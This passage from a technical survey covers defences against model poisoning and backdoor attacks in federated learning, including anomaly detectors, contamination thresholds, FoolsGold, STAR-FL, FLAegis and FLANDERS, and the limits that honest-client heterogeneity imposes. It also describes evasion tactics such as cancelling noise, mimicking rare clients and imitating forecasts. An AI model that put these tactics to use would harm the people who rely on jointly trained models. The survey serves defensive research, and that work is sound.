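With PCA, changing the number of components by one can move the poison between the residual and the score along the components. Suppose honest clients differ mainly in how long they trained, and colluding clients cause the second-largest direction of variation. The poison then appears in the residual if the server keeps one component, but only in the score along the components if it keeps two. A server that uses only one of these scores can therefore miss the attack after adding or removing one component.

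The number of clients per round affects every detector. In the earlier PCA example, with 100 clients and a million weights, a shared push had to be longer than about 33 before the first component began to detect it. With 20 clients and the same 10% of attackers, the threshold rises to about 50, so the two colluding clients can each push about 50% harder without being detected this way. LOF also has fewer usable values of $k$, and an autoencoder has fewer updates to train on.

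Even two versions of the same detector can perform very differently. CBLOF groups the data into clusters and scores points by their distance from the large ones, with or without weighting by cluster size. It had the highest average of the unsupervised detectors in *ADBench*, but Bouman and colleagues found the weighted version the worst of their 32 detectors, with a mean AUC of 0.519. The unweighted version scored 0.741. The software used in *ADBench* omits the weighting by default, which probably explains the disagreement.

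### Contamination and other thresholds

An AUC measures only how well a detector ranks the updates, and the server still has to decide how many to drop. A detector with a respectable AUC can miss most of the poisoned updates when the threshold is set to keep false alarms low. In the *RIFT* rerun, the isolation forest had an average AUC of 0.756 and LOF had an average of 0.648. If the scores of honest and poisoned updates follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that drops 5% of honest updates would catch only 25% of poisoned updates at the isolation forest's AUC and 13% at LOF's.

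The usual threshold is the contamination setting, which *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) defines as the expected fraction of anomalies. If a server sets it to 10% and 100 clients take part, the server drops the ten updates with the highest anomaly scores in every round. If nobody is attacking, it discards 500 honest updates over 50 rounds. If the same clients look unusual each time, the model learns nothing from their data.

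The same 10% setting is too low when 20 of 100 clients are attacking, because at least ten poisoned updates stay in. It is often too low even when it matches the average share of attackers. If 10% of a very large population is malicious and the server picks 100 clients at random, more than ten attackers take part in 42% of rounds. A contamination setting of 18% would be high enough in about 99.5% of rounds, but it would drop an average of eight honest clients per round even if the detector ranked every client perfectly.

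The contamination setting is coarser in rounds with few clients. Common software places the threshold at a percentile of the scores, so at least one update scores above the threshold as long as the highest score is not tied. With ten clients, contamination settings of 1% and 10% therefore both remove one client.

A fixed score threshold avoids dropping a set share of the updates. By default, scikit-learn flags updates that score above 0.5 with an isolation forest or above 1.5 with LOF. In the hard eight-client example, both rules flag the poisoned pair, P and Q, and the honest update G, provided LOF's $k$ is between 2 and 4. When no client is unusual, LOF's rule flags no updates.

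The same LOF score can indicate different degrees of abnormality for different inputs. Distances between raw updates are nearly equal, so their LOF scores are all close to 1. In the earlier example, where the attacker adds a harmful change a tenth as long as the update, the poisoned update would score about 1.0025. To reach 1.5, a poisoned update in the same model would need to be almost twice as long as an honest one.

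Other rules set the threshold from the current round's scores. *ASMR* (2025) calculates a score like LOF's from the cosine distances between clients' models, sorts the clients by score, and cuts at the largest gap. If we apply this rule to the LOF scores in the hard example, the result depends heavily on $k$. At $k = 4$ the largest gap lies between P and the main group, so the server drops G, P and Q. At $k = 2$ it lies between G and the poisoned pair, so the server drops only G and keeps both poisoned updates. Unequal scores have a largest gap even when every client is honest, so the rule drops at least one client in every round.

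Using the mean score as the threshold can also cause many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues criticise an autoencoder defence for doing this with the mean error.

A limit of three median absolute deviations above the median adapts better. If honest scores follow a bell curve and there is no attack, the limit is about 2.0 standard deviations above the honest mean and flags about two clients out of 100. If 20% of clients are malicious and all score very high, the limit rises to 3.1 standard deviations. At 40%, it reaches 6.8. The rule therefore gives few false alarms when there is no attack and still catches extreme updates under a moderate one, but it lets higher scores through as the attack grows. It also depends on the shape of the honest scores, which can easily depart from a bell curve if a few groups of clients have unusual data.

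### Averaging detectors and averaging rounds

If no single detector is reliable, a server could combine several. Since PCA, kernel PCA and LOF can share one table of inner products, combining them adds very little computation. Their scores have different units, so the server would normally average their ranks rather than the scores themselves.

Averaging detectors removes only the errors they do not share. In the hard example, the isolation forest, LOF with $k = 3$, the PCA residual, the kernel score without components and the elliptic envelope all rank G first, Q second and P third, so averaging the five gives the same wrong order. In the easier variant, the forest and LOF correctly rank P and Q first, but the PCA residual ranks them as the two most normal updates, so adding it to the average makes the result worse.

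Combining several runs of one method can reduce noise. *FedUP* (2025) describes FedDMC, a defence that reduces the dimensionality of updates with PCA, clusters them with a binary tree, and adds a "self-ensemble" step to make detection more robust.

Averaging over rounds can help much more if the detector's errors are independent from round to round. Suppose a detector catches 60% of poisoned updates and flags 5% of honest ones. If the server excludes clients flagged in at least four of their last ten rounds, it excludes 95% of persistent attackers and only 0.1% of honest clients.

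In practice, a detector's errors are often not independent across rounds, because a client with rare data looks unusual in every round. Most of the repeatedly flagged clients that F-Secure investigated were legitimate. An attacker also gets several rounds before the server acts, and a single round can be enough to plant a backdoor. In a system with millions of phones, few clients take part often enough to build up a record.

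A server can respond to a suspicious update immediately and still take earlier rounds into account. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), the server reduces a flagged client's weight in the aggregation for several rounds, which made training more stable against adaptive attacks. Its detector looks for sudden changes in the loss that clients report, not in their model weights. The same lasting penalty would work with any anomaly score, though it would also prolong the effect of each false alarm.

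### Choosing a detector without labels

A server with labelled attacks could test every detector and setting and keep the best. Without labels, it would need another way to tell whether a detector is working. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven strategies for choosing a detector without labels. The researchers built 297 candidates from eight detectors with different settings, then used each strategy to pick one candidate for each of 39 data sets.

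Other researchers had designed three of the strategies for this purpose. One ranks detectors by how easily a classifier can separate their top-scoring points from the rest. Another checks whether the scores of the normal points lie close together. The third splits the scores into a high group and a low group and measures how distinct the groups are. None did significantly better than picking a candidate at random.

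The other four rely on agreement between candidates, for example by choosing the one whose ranking is most similar to the other candidates' rankings. They beat random choice but not an isolation forest with randomly chosen settings, so a user would have gained nothing by running all 297 candidates instead of one forest.

Both approaches have a further weakness under attack. The first strategy would favour detectors that flag an honest client with rare data, because that client is easier to separate than colluding clients with similar updates. Agreement fails in the hard example, as averaging does, because all five detectors would remove G first.

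A server can instead create its own tests by training a few models on public data, poisoning some of them with known attacks, and checking which settings catch the poisoned models at an acceptable false alarm rate. The choice then depends on labels and on how closely the simulated clients and attacks resemble the real ones, but the server can measure both missed attacks and false alarms.

Until a server has such tests, the evidence supports these starting points:

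| Conditions | Detector to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of mixed statistics, few attackers | Isolation forest | Small samples per tree; enough trees for stable scores |
| Several groups of honest clients, each larger than any group of colluding clients | LOF | Results for a range of $k$ |
| Similar honest clients, attackers who push in a shared direction | PCA, scored along the leading components | One component more and one fewer; update lengths |
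| Honest updates on a curve, some clean updates for tuning | Kernel PCA | Kernel width, recalculated each round |
| Thousands of clean past models, few features | Elliptic envelope or one-class SVM | False alarm rate on newer clean models |
| Large clean history of updates to the same network | Autoencoder | Whether it beats the plain distance from a robust average |
| Attack confined to one layer | Any of these, run on each layer separately | Total false alarms over all layers |
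| Fewer than about 20 clients per round | None on a single round; combine scores over rounds | Whether the same clients return often enough |
| Attackers may approach half of the clients | None of these alone; add trusted data | Whether the trusted data resemble the clients' data |

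## Which updates are the poisoned ones: the strays, the tight cluster or the minority?

Once a server has separated the updates into groups, it still has to decide which group to drop. Most of the detectors covered so far remove the strays, the updates that lie far from the rest. Other defences remove updates that resemble one another too closely, or whichever group is smaller. In the eight-client example, where P and Q are poisoned and G is an honest client with rare data, these rules remove different clients:

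| Rule | Hard version | Easier variant |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the two highest scores from an isolation forest | G and Q | P and Q |
| Drop the two updates that are closest together | P and Q | P and Q |
| Split the updates with k-means and drop the smaller cluster | G, P and Q | P and Q |

In the hard version, dropping the smaller cluster removes all the poisoned updates but helps very little. The mean of the remaining updates is 0.87 from the honest mean, compared with 0.96 if the server filters nothing.

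A further option is to compare each client with its own past.

### Strays

The best argument for removing strays is that a lone attacker's update has no other poisoned updates to cluster with, and one attacker can be enough to plant a backdoor. Attacks that add noise to an update, flip its signs or multiply it also move it far from the others.

FoolsGold, the best-known defence against colluding clients, needs help with lone attackers. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) introduced it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. It penalises clients for sending similar updates, and it did worst against a single attacker. In a test with one lone attacker and five colluding ones at the same time, FoolsGold alone failed to stop the lone attacker, and Multi-Krum, configured for one attacker, failed to stop the colluding group. Using the two defences together stopped both attacks.

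The argument is much weaker when attackers collude, because similar poisoned updates make one another look less anomalous. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum removed honest clients when their updates varied more than the attackers' did. Multi-Krum failed once attackers made up more than a third of the clients, even though the researchers had set its parameter for the number of attackers to the exact figure.

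### Suspicious similarity

FoolsGold assumes that honest clients have different data and so send different updates, while colluding clients share a goal and send similar ones. It targets sybils, fake clients that one attacker creates to gain influence. The server takes these steps in each round:

1. Add up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. The server can restrict this to the most important weights in the output layer.
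3. If client $j$ has a closer match than client $i$ does, multiply their similarity by $v_i/v_j$ when scoring $i$, where $v$ is each client's highest similarity to anyone.
4. Set each client's influence $a_i$ to one minus its highest remaining similarity, then divide by the largest $a_i$ so that the most distinctive client gets 1.
5. Replace $a_i$ with $\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and multiply the client's update by the result.

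The last step sets any influence below 0.38 to zero and any above 0.62 to one. The third step protects honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker. Suppose an honest client has a similarity of 0.70 to an attacker, and the attacker has a similarity of 0.99 to an accomplice. The server lowers the 0.70 to 0.49. If the most distinctive client resembles no other client, this raises the honest client's final influence from 0 to 0.52.

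In the main MNIST tests, each of ten honest clients held images of a single digit, and the attackers relabelled 1s as 7s. Without a defence, two attackers made the model classify 96.2% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold prevented the attack even when 990 colluding clients joined the ten honest ones, a case in which a rule that trusts the majority would fail.

One digit per client is the ideal case for FoolsGold, because honest updates then differ about as much as they can. But Fung and colleagues also increased the overlap between clients' data until all honest clients had the same mix of classes. With five attackers and ten honest clients, attack success stayed below 1% at every level of overlap, on both digits and faces.

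Adding up updates over many rounds could still cause serious false alarms. Suppose the updates of honest clients with similar data share a small common direction and are otherwise independent noise, giving them a cosine similarity of 0.1 in a single round. After $T$ rounds, the similarity of their totals is $T/(T+9)$, which is 0.92 after 100 rounds. If one honest client has rare data and a similarity of only 0.1 to everyone else, it sets the scale in step 4. From about round 18, the server would ignore all the ordinary clients and learn only from the rare one. A lone attacker with a distinctive update could have the same effect. Fung and colleagues left the history out of most of their experiments, and in the overlap tests no honest client was much more distinctive than the others.

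*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also warns that honest participants can have similar histories, which would increase false alarms. *CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021) kept cosine similarity and added a reputation scheme that raises or lowers each client's standing according to its record.

Attackers can also make their updates less similar. Two of them can add the same random noise with opposite signs, which hides the resemblance but cancels when the updates are summed. This defeated FoolsGold when FoolsGold compared all the weights, but not when it compared only the most important ones, fewer than 10% of the total. When it compared only 1%, honest clients began to look like colluders and accuracy fell. Attackers can also monitor how similar their own updates are and send poison only when the similarity is low. At the strictest threshold that Fung and colleagues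 discuss, this takes at least ten fake clients for each honest client who holds the targeted class. That makes the attack harder, but perhaps not much harder if accounts are free.

In some poisoning attacks, such as the one *XFED* (2026) presents, the attackers don't coordinate, so a similarity rule has much less to detect.

### STAR-FL: similarity and history together

STAR-FL, from August 2026, applies the similarity rule to backdoors. The server reduces the last-layer updates with PCA, splits them into two clusters with k-means, and treats the cluster whose updates have the higher average cosine similarity to one another as malicious. STAR-FL supports this choice with plots of the reduced updates.

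The server also predicts each client's update from a moving average of its past updates, and measures the cosine similarity between the prediction and what the client sends. It divides these similarities into groups and flags the smaller group. STAR-FL's second check therefore treats the majority as honest, though its first does not. The paper is inconsistent about how to combine the checks. In the text, the server removes clients that fail both, but in the algorithm it removes clients that fail either, which would cause many more false alarms.

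Finally, the server counts how many of the remaining updates are positive and how many are negative for each weight. If the two counts are nearly equal, it reverses the change to that weight.

In the experiments, the server sampled ten of 20 clients per round. With 30% of clients malicious, the results were:

| Data set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FoolsGold | Attack success, STAR-FL | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, STAR-FL |
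|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 39.5% | 3.6% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 71.3% | 4.1% | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 43.0% | 7.0% | 59.3% | 53.6% |

The defence works well in these tests, but they provide little evidence on whether the tight cluster is the malicious one. With two of the 20 clients (10%) malicious, the sign rule alone held attack success to 1.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10, and the similarity check alone held it to 2.0% and 4.6%. The server sampled both attackers in just 24% of rounds, so in the other rounds no two poisoned updates could resemble each other.

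The similarity check may also partly measure cluster size. PCA subtracts the round's mean, so the two cluster centres lie on opposite sides of zero, with the smaller cluster's centre further out. Updates in the same cluster make smaller angles with one another when they are far from zero, so the smaller cluster tends to have the higher cosine similarity even if it is no tighter. This would help the check find poisoned updates while attackers are a minority, but would make it more likely to flag honest updates if attackers became the majority.

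The check fails in the hard eight-client example. K-means groups G with P and Q, and because G points in a different direction from them, that cluster's average similarity is only 0.35. The five ordinary honest updates average 0.73, so the server would treat them as malicious.

Attack success also rose when the data were heterogeneous. With 30% malicious clients and an alpha of 0.5, it was 20.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% on CIFAR-10, even though STAR-FL set the number of clusters from the data in these tests.

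### The minority

Other defences treat similarity as a sign of honesty. *GShield* (2025) also clusters updates by cosine similarity, but treats the dominant, dense cluster as honest. If honest clients are the majority and train on related data, they should form the largest group, so the server does not need to know how the attack works.

FLAegis, for example, drops the minority. It turns the weights into letters, computes the cosine matrix and applies spectral clustering, which treats clients as points in a network and looks for groups that are only weakly connected to each other. If it finds more than one group, it splits the clients into two and drops the smaller group. It then combines the remaining updates with a robust aggregation rule.

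Mármol Campos and colleagues tested it on handwritten characters from 50 writers, all of whom took part in every round. Detection accuracy here means the share of clients, honest or malicious, that the server classified correctly:

| Attack | 10% malicious | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LIE: shift the average update slightly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Min-max: push as far as possible without standing out | 72.6% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
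| Mimic: copy one unusual honest client | 94.2% | 86.8% | 82.2% |

The detection result for min-max at 10% is worse than it looks, since a server that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate. With no attackers, detection accuracy was between 76% and 82%, so the server dropped about a fifth of the honest clients. The robust rule limited the damage from these errors, and the final model was still about 83% accurate in both cases.

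The high detection rates do not show that the minority rule is better than the similarity rule. In LIE, min-max and mimic, the colluding clients send the same poisoned update, so they are both the smaller group and the tighter one. A similarity rule would detect mimic especially easily, but it would also penalise the honest client that the attackers copy.

Mármol Campos and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are attackers, and they test with at most 40%. If attackers outnumber honest clients in a round, the rule discards the wrong updates. For example, if six attackers and four honest clients form two clearly separate clusters, the server drops the four honest updates and averages the six poisoned ones, which raises the attackers' share of the average from 60% to 100%.

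This can happen even when attackers are a small minority overall. Suppose they control 20% of a large population and the server samples ten clients per round. The probability that at least six are attackers is

$$\sum_{x=6}^{10} \binom{10}{x}\, 0.2^x\, 0.8^{10-x} \approx 0.0064 .$$

That is about one round in 157, so over 100 rounds there is a 47% chance of at least one such round. In a further 2.6% of rounds, attackers and honest clients are equal in number, and the rule has no basis for choosing between them.

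Larger rounds help a lot. With 50 clients per round and the same 20%, attackers outnumber honest clients in about one round in two million. At 40%, they outnumber them in 5.7% of rounds. The rule can also fail when attackers are still a minority, if honest clients form several groups. The clustering defences in the 2024 comparison, which also dropped the smaller cluster, failed at 40%.

### Comparing a client with its own past

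FLANDERS avoids comparing groups by forecasting what each client will send. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series*, argue that honest training follows regular patterns, so honest models are more predictable than poisoned ones. The server arranges the round's models in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one row per weight and one column per client, and forecasts the next matrix as

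$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B ,$$

where $A$ captures how weights influence one another and $B$ how clients do. It fits $A$ and $B$ to recent rounds by adjusting each in turn. A client's score is the squared distance between the model it sends and the forecast. The server keeps the clients with the lowest scores, and replaces the flagged models with earlier or global ones before it fits the next forecast.

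To test the basic assumption, the researchers followed one honest and one malicious client for 50 rounds on MNIST. Under all four attacks, consecutive models from the honest client shared significantly more information than those from the malicious one, though two clients are a small sample. In the main experiments, when 80 of 100 clients were malicious, FLANDERS identified every attacker and flagged no honest client, for all four attacks on all four data sets. The shared model's accuracy on MNIST was between 75% and 84%, compared with 11% to 21% without a defence.

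In these tests, Gabrielli and colleagues set the number of clients to keep to exactly the number of honest ones, although they present the filter as not needing to know the number of attackers. The results therefore show that the scores ranked the clients correctly, but not that a server could have chosen the right cut-off. If the server had expected 20 attackers when there were 80, it would have kept at least 60 poisoned models.

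The filter sometimes did worse against fewer attackers. When 20% of clients were malicious, it was still perfect against three of the attacks, but it caught only 13% of the attackers using an optimised attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Picking 20 clients at random would have caught 20% of them. The optimised attack moves its updates further from the honest ones when more clients are malicious, which would explain why it was easier to detect when 80% were.

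It is also unclear how much the forecast contributes. To save computation, the server uses only 500 randomly chosen weights, so $A$ has 250,000 entries and $B$ has 10,000. The two most recent changes between rounds supply at most 100,000 numbers to fit these 260,000 entries. A simpler comparison, such as the distance from the client's previous model, would be a useful baseline.

Attackers who are present from the start are a bigger problem. The server has no history in the first round, so it has to rely on a robust aggregation rule, and none of the usual ones can withstand an attacker majority. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues acknowledge in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series* that a client who poisons from the first round may get a low score in the second. In the MNIST run they plot with 80% malicious clients, the attack starts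 in round three. The claim about malicious majorities therefore depends on some initial clean rounds.

FLANDERS also needs frequent updates from the same clients. For a client without recent history, it measures the update's distance from the current global model, which is an ordinary outlier test. The method therefore suits a group of hospitals or banks that take part in every round much better than it suits millions of phones.

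An attacker who knows which weights the server checks can run the same forecast and send the predicted values. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 25% with plain averaging but 10% when FLANDERS filtered the models first, because it selected the attackers' models over honest ones. When the attackers guessed wrongly which weights the server checked, FLANDERS performed about as well as plain averaging. Gabrielli and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks and left backdoors for future work.

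STAR-FL's history check addresses backdoors, but in its Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests most attackers poisoned only every third round, which made their behaviour inconsistent. An attacker who sent similar poison every round would have a more consistent history.

### Choosing a rule for a given system

The evidence favours different rules for different attacks:

| Attack | Rule with the most support | When it fails |
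|---|---|---|
| One attacker, or independent attackers, making large changes | Remove strays | Honest clients with rare data are further out |
| Many fake clients flipping the same labels | Remove very similar updates | Honest clients are nearly as similar, or attackers add noise that cancels out |
| Colluding clients, safely below half of every round | Remove the smaller cluster | Honest clients split into groups |
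| Untargeted attack that starts after clean rounds, with the same clients each time | Remove unpredictable updates | Attackers imitate the forecast |
| One attacker planting a backdoor with a small change | None of them | |

An operator can test these rules before relying on one by running a pilot with trusted clients and realistic data. The pilot can measure how similar the closest honest clients are, how large the smallest honest cluster is, and how well past updates predict new ones. The operator can then add simulated attackers, alone and in groups, with some starting in round one and others later. The similarity rule is reasonable if colluding attackers are more similar to each other than 99% of honest pairs are, even after adding noise, but not if many honest pairs are just as similar. The minority rule requires honest clients to stay in one large cluster and each round to include enough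 clients that attackers almost never outnumber honest ones.

In live training, outside information can help identify which group of updates is malicious. *EnCAgg* (2026) assumes that the server knows of at least two honest clients, whose updates it uses as references. The attackers it considers may behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust, which would undermine a rule based only on clients' past behaviour. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) has a trusted server rank updates by their loss, a measure of prediction error, and needs only one client per round to be honest.

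A server with a few hundred clean labelled examples could apply the same idea to clusters. It would average the updates in each cluster into a model, then compare the two models' errors on each class. This should expose label flipping and most untargeted attacks, whichever cluster is larger, but it could easily miss a backdoor.

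## When honest clients differ: false alarms, missed poison and attempted repairs

In the hard eight-client example, G is honest and P and Q are poisoned. The eight updates could look the same if G came from an attacker and P and Q came from two honest clients with the same rare kind of data. Every detector would give the same scores in both cases, although the server should keep G and reject P and Q in the first case and do the reverse in the second.

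This ambiguity limits every filter that relies only on the updates. Differences between honest clients also cause ordinary errors, and better design can reduce some of them.

### One set of updates, two explanations

Suppose 50 clients take part in a round. Forty send updates close to one point, and ten send updates close to another. The ten could be hospitals that treat a rare disease, or attackers who send exactly the updates such hospitals would send.

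If a filter removes the ten, its detection rate in the second case is 100%, but its false alarm rate for the rare hospitals in the first case is also 100%. If it decides at random and removes them 60% of the time, both rates are 60%. Without other information, no choice of detector, features or threshold can make the two rates differ.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, make the same point about a single client whose update looks "weird". The server should ignore the update if the client is malicious, but the update provides valuable specialised information if the client merely has unusual data.

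Some researchers still don't address the problem. *LEAN* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models across clients with poor connections, assumes every client is honest, to avoid having to distinguish attackers from honest clients whose data differ.

### How large the error must be

The ambiguity also limits how accurately a server can average. Suppose the group of 40 is at 0 and the group of ten is at a distance $D$. The correct mean is $0.2D$ if all 50 clients are honest and 0 if the ten are attackers, so any mean the server outputs is at least $0.1D$ away from one of these values.

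Let $\zeta^2$ be the mean squared distance of honest updates from their own mean. In the first case it is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times D^2$, so $D = 2.5\zeta$ and the error is at least $0.25\zeta$. If the ambiguous group makes up a share $\delta$ of the clients, the same steps give a squared error of at least

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)} .$$

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar result for whole training runs. They assume that at most a share $\delta$ of clients are attackers, and that the honest clients' gradients have a mean squared distance of at most $\zeta^2$ from their average, whatever the current model. For any training algorithm, some set of clients then exists for which the final model's average loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$, however many rounds the training lasts. Here $\mu$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves.

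Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object that a fixed limit on the differences is unrealistic, even for fitting a straight line. Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and two clients have gradients of $\theta$ and 0. Their mean squared distance from the average is $\theta^2/4$, which can be as large as you like. Allouah and colleagues let the differences grow with the average gradient:

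$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla L_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $L_{\mathcal H}$ is their average loss. $G^2$ limits the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and $B^2$ limits how quickly disagreement grows with that gradient.

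With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, they prove that an algorithm can guarantee a limited error $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f} .$$

The proof again compares two cases. In both, the first $f$ clients have one loss function, the last $f$ have another, and those in between have a third. The attackers are the first $f$ clients in one case and the last $f$ in the other, and no single model does well in both.

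For ten attackers among 50 clients, the formulas give:

| $B^2$ | Share of attackers at which all guarantees fail | Factor multiplying $G^2/(8\mu)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 22% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20% | no limit on the error |

Allouah and colleagues also tested robust aggregation on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. All four rules they tried failed to converge once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients, well below the traditional limit of one half.

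Attackers may also slow training. With $B^2 = 2$ and ten attackers among 50 clients, Allouah and colleagues can guarantee only a third of the normal convergence rate, even with the best possible aggregation rule. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

### What the theorems leave open

These worst-case results show that some combinations of honest clients and attackers defeat every algorithm, but a particular group of clients may be much easier to protect. The results also concern the average loss, which a successful backdoor can leave almost unchanged.

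A record of earlier rounds can help a detector when attackers change their behaviour partway through training, as in the attacks that FLANDERS handles best. It does not by itself overcome the limit, because an attacker who behaves from the start like a client with rare data leaves the same history as an honest client with such data.

Outside information can help much more. If the server has trusted examples of the rare disease, or someone checks that the ten hospitals really treat it, the two cases no longer look the same and the argument doesn't apply.

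Karimireddy and colleagues point out another exception. If the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all honest gradients are zero at the best model, so $G$ is zero and the error can shrink towards zero. Honest clients then agree increasingly as training goes on, which makes disruptive updates easier to spot. The proof requires $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ depends on the aggregation rule. With 20% attackers and $c = 1$, honest gradients could differ from their average by only about 29% of that average's length. A model that large can also learn a backdoor alongside its normal task, so this exception offers little reassurance against such attacks.

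### Rare clients

Robust rules can fail on heterogeneous data even without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network with 20 honest clients on a version of MNIST in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) 82.6%, and the median 80.4%. The three lower figures correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

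Isolation forests and LOF are the detectors most likely to remove a lone rare client, because they measure isolation directly. An autoencoder trained on the same round is not much better.

Filters based on the length of an update are a particular problem for clients that the model serves badly. Some systems give these clients more influence, an approach known as fair federated learning. In one version, each client multiplies its update by its own loss. If two clients would otherwise send updates of equal length, but one has a loss of 2.0 and the other 0.5, the first sends an update four times as long as the second. An attacker who exaggerates an update also makes it longer, so the filter can mistake a badly served client for an attacker.

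*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on three image datasets and one dataset of news articles, with ten honest clients and four attackers in each round. An existing length filter caught 61% to 69% of poisoned updates, averaged over seven attacks. It also rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses, and 92% of these clients' updates under the worst attack on MNIST. The filter could reject four updates per round, so when it missed attackers, it could instead reject updates from the clients that the system was meant to help.

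Low false alarm rates on similar data are therefore weak evidence of how a defence will treat honest clients whose data differ. *FedEDAuth* (2026), a defence for systems that detect counterfeit computer chips, caught every poisoning client without flagging an honest one. But the paper warns that honest clients may vary more when their data are heterogeneous, which would narrow the gap between them and the attackers.

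### Poison inside the honest spread

When honest updates are more spread out, poisoned ones have more room to hide. In 2024, Li and Dai, in *BackdoorIndicator*, tested FLAME, the clustering defence that had done well in several earlier comparisons. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with 100 clients at an alpha of 0.2, with ten clients taking part in each round. A single attacker tried to plant a backdoor, at four different strengths:

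| Strength of the attack | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.0% | 44.2% | 83.0% |
| Second weakest | 1.6% | 44.0% | 88.1% |
| Second strongest | 38.8% | 40.1% | 90.8% |
| Strongest | 100.0% | 33.6% | 13.0% |

Against the two weakest attacks, FLAME was far worse than removing clients at random, which would have caught the attacker about 44% of the time. Li and Dai explain that a poisoned update can be closer to an honest update than other honest updates are.

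In these cases the filter helps the attacker. With nine honest clients and one attacker, a false alarm rate of 44.2% removes about four of the honest clients, which raises the attacker's share of the average from 10% to about 17%. FLAME discarded a third of the honest updates even against the strongest attack, which it always caught.

The test used only one level of heterogeneity, so it can't establish the level at which FLAME begins to fail. But it shows that a good detection rate against one attack can fall to zero when the same attacker makes smaller changes.

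Attackers who know how a filter works can keep their updates within the spread of honest ones. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested such an attack on a heart-disease model trained by four hospitals. With plain averaging, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by only 0.3 percentage points. It fell by 9.5 points with the median and by 8.6 with the geometric median. Most of this damage was not visible in the average accuracy.

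A wider spread among honest updates weakens PCA and the elliptic envelope most, because both measure each deviation relative to the variation in its direction. If an attack moves an update by 4 in a direction where honest updates have a standard deviation of 1, it adds 16 to the update's squared Mahalanobis distance. If more varied data raise the standard deviation to 3, the same attack adds only 1.8. A one-class support vector machine has a similar problem because its boundary must enclose a larger region.

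### Several honest groups

Honest clients may also form separate groups with no clients in between. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of clients each hold either +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. The true mean is close to 0, but the median is +1 or −1, depending on which group has the extra member.

Differences between honest clients most affect rules that split updates into two clusters and drop the smaller one, because these rules remove honest clients whenever the split separates one honest group from another. LOF can keep a group if each member has enough similar updates nearby, but random sampling makes this unreliable. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a large population and the server samples 25 clients per round. With $k = 4$, the group needs at least five members in the round to look normal, and it has fewer than five in 42% of rounds. The filter can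 therefore accept the same honest clients in one round and reject them in the next.

A one-class support vector machine can enclose each honest group separately, but it would enclose a group of colluding clients just as readily.

### Data size, training time and compression

Two honest clients can send very different updates even if their data have the same mix of classes. A client with three times as much data takes three times as many training steps per pass, and if the steps point in similar directions, its update is up to three times as long. A small client's update may be noisier because it comes from fewer examples.

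The server can't correct for this simply by expecting small clients to be unusual. In Malkani's heart-disease data, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, sent the most distant updates. When nobody attacked, the robust rules gave it 0.49 to 0.66 of an equal share of influence. But in a set of skin images from six centres, the larger centres tended to send the more distant updates. The median gave the largest centre, which had 53.4% of the images, only 0.48 of an equal share.

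Weighting clients by data size can cause a different problem. When Malkani weighted the median this way, the largest skin centre alone determined the result. Accuracy on another centre's images fell to 43.1%, from 74.3% under weighted averaging. Malkani recommends counting every client equally when filtering, and applying the weights only when averaging the remaining updates.

Compression can look even more suspicious. Suppose a client with a slow connection sends only the largest 10% of its changes and replaces the rest with zeros. If the changes follow a bell curve, its update is about 34% shorter than the full one, and 90% of its entries are zero. The problem is worst for an isolation forest that uses summary statistics. For example, SecureFed-AI's 11 statistics include both the length of the update and the share of near-zero entries, so a single cut could isolate this client.

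These errors are easier to fix than the others, because the server often has a record of each client's compression setting and number of training steps. It can compare each client with others that have the same settings, or compress every update in the same way before scoring it.

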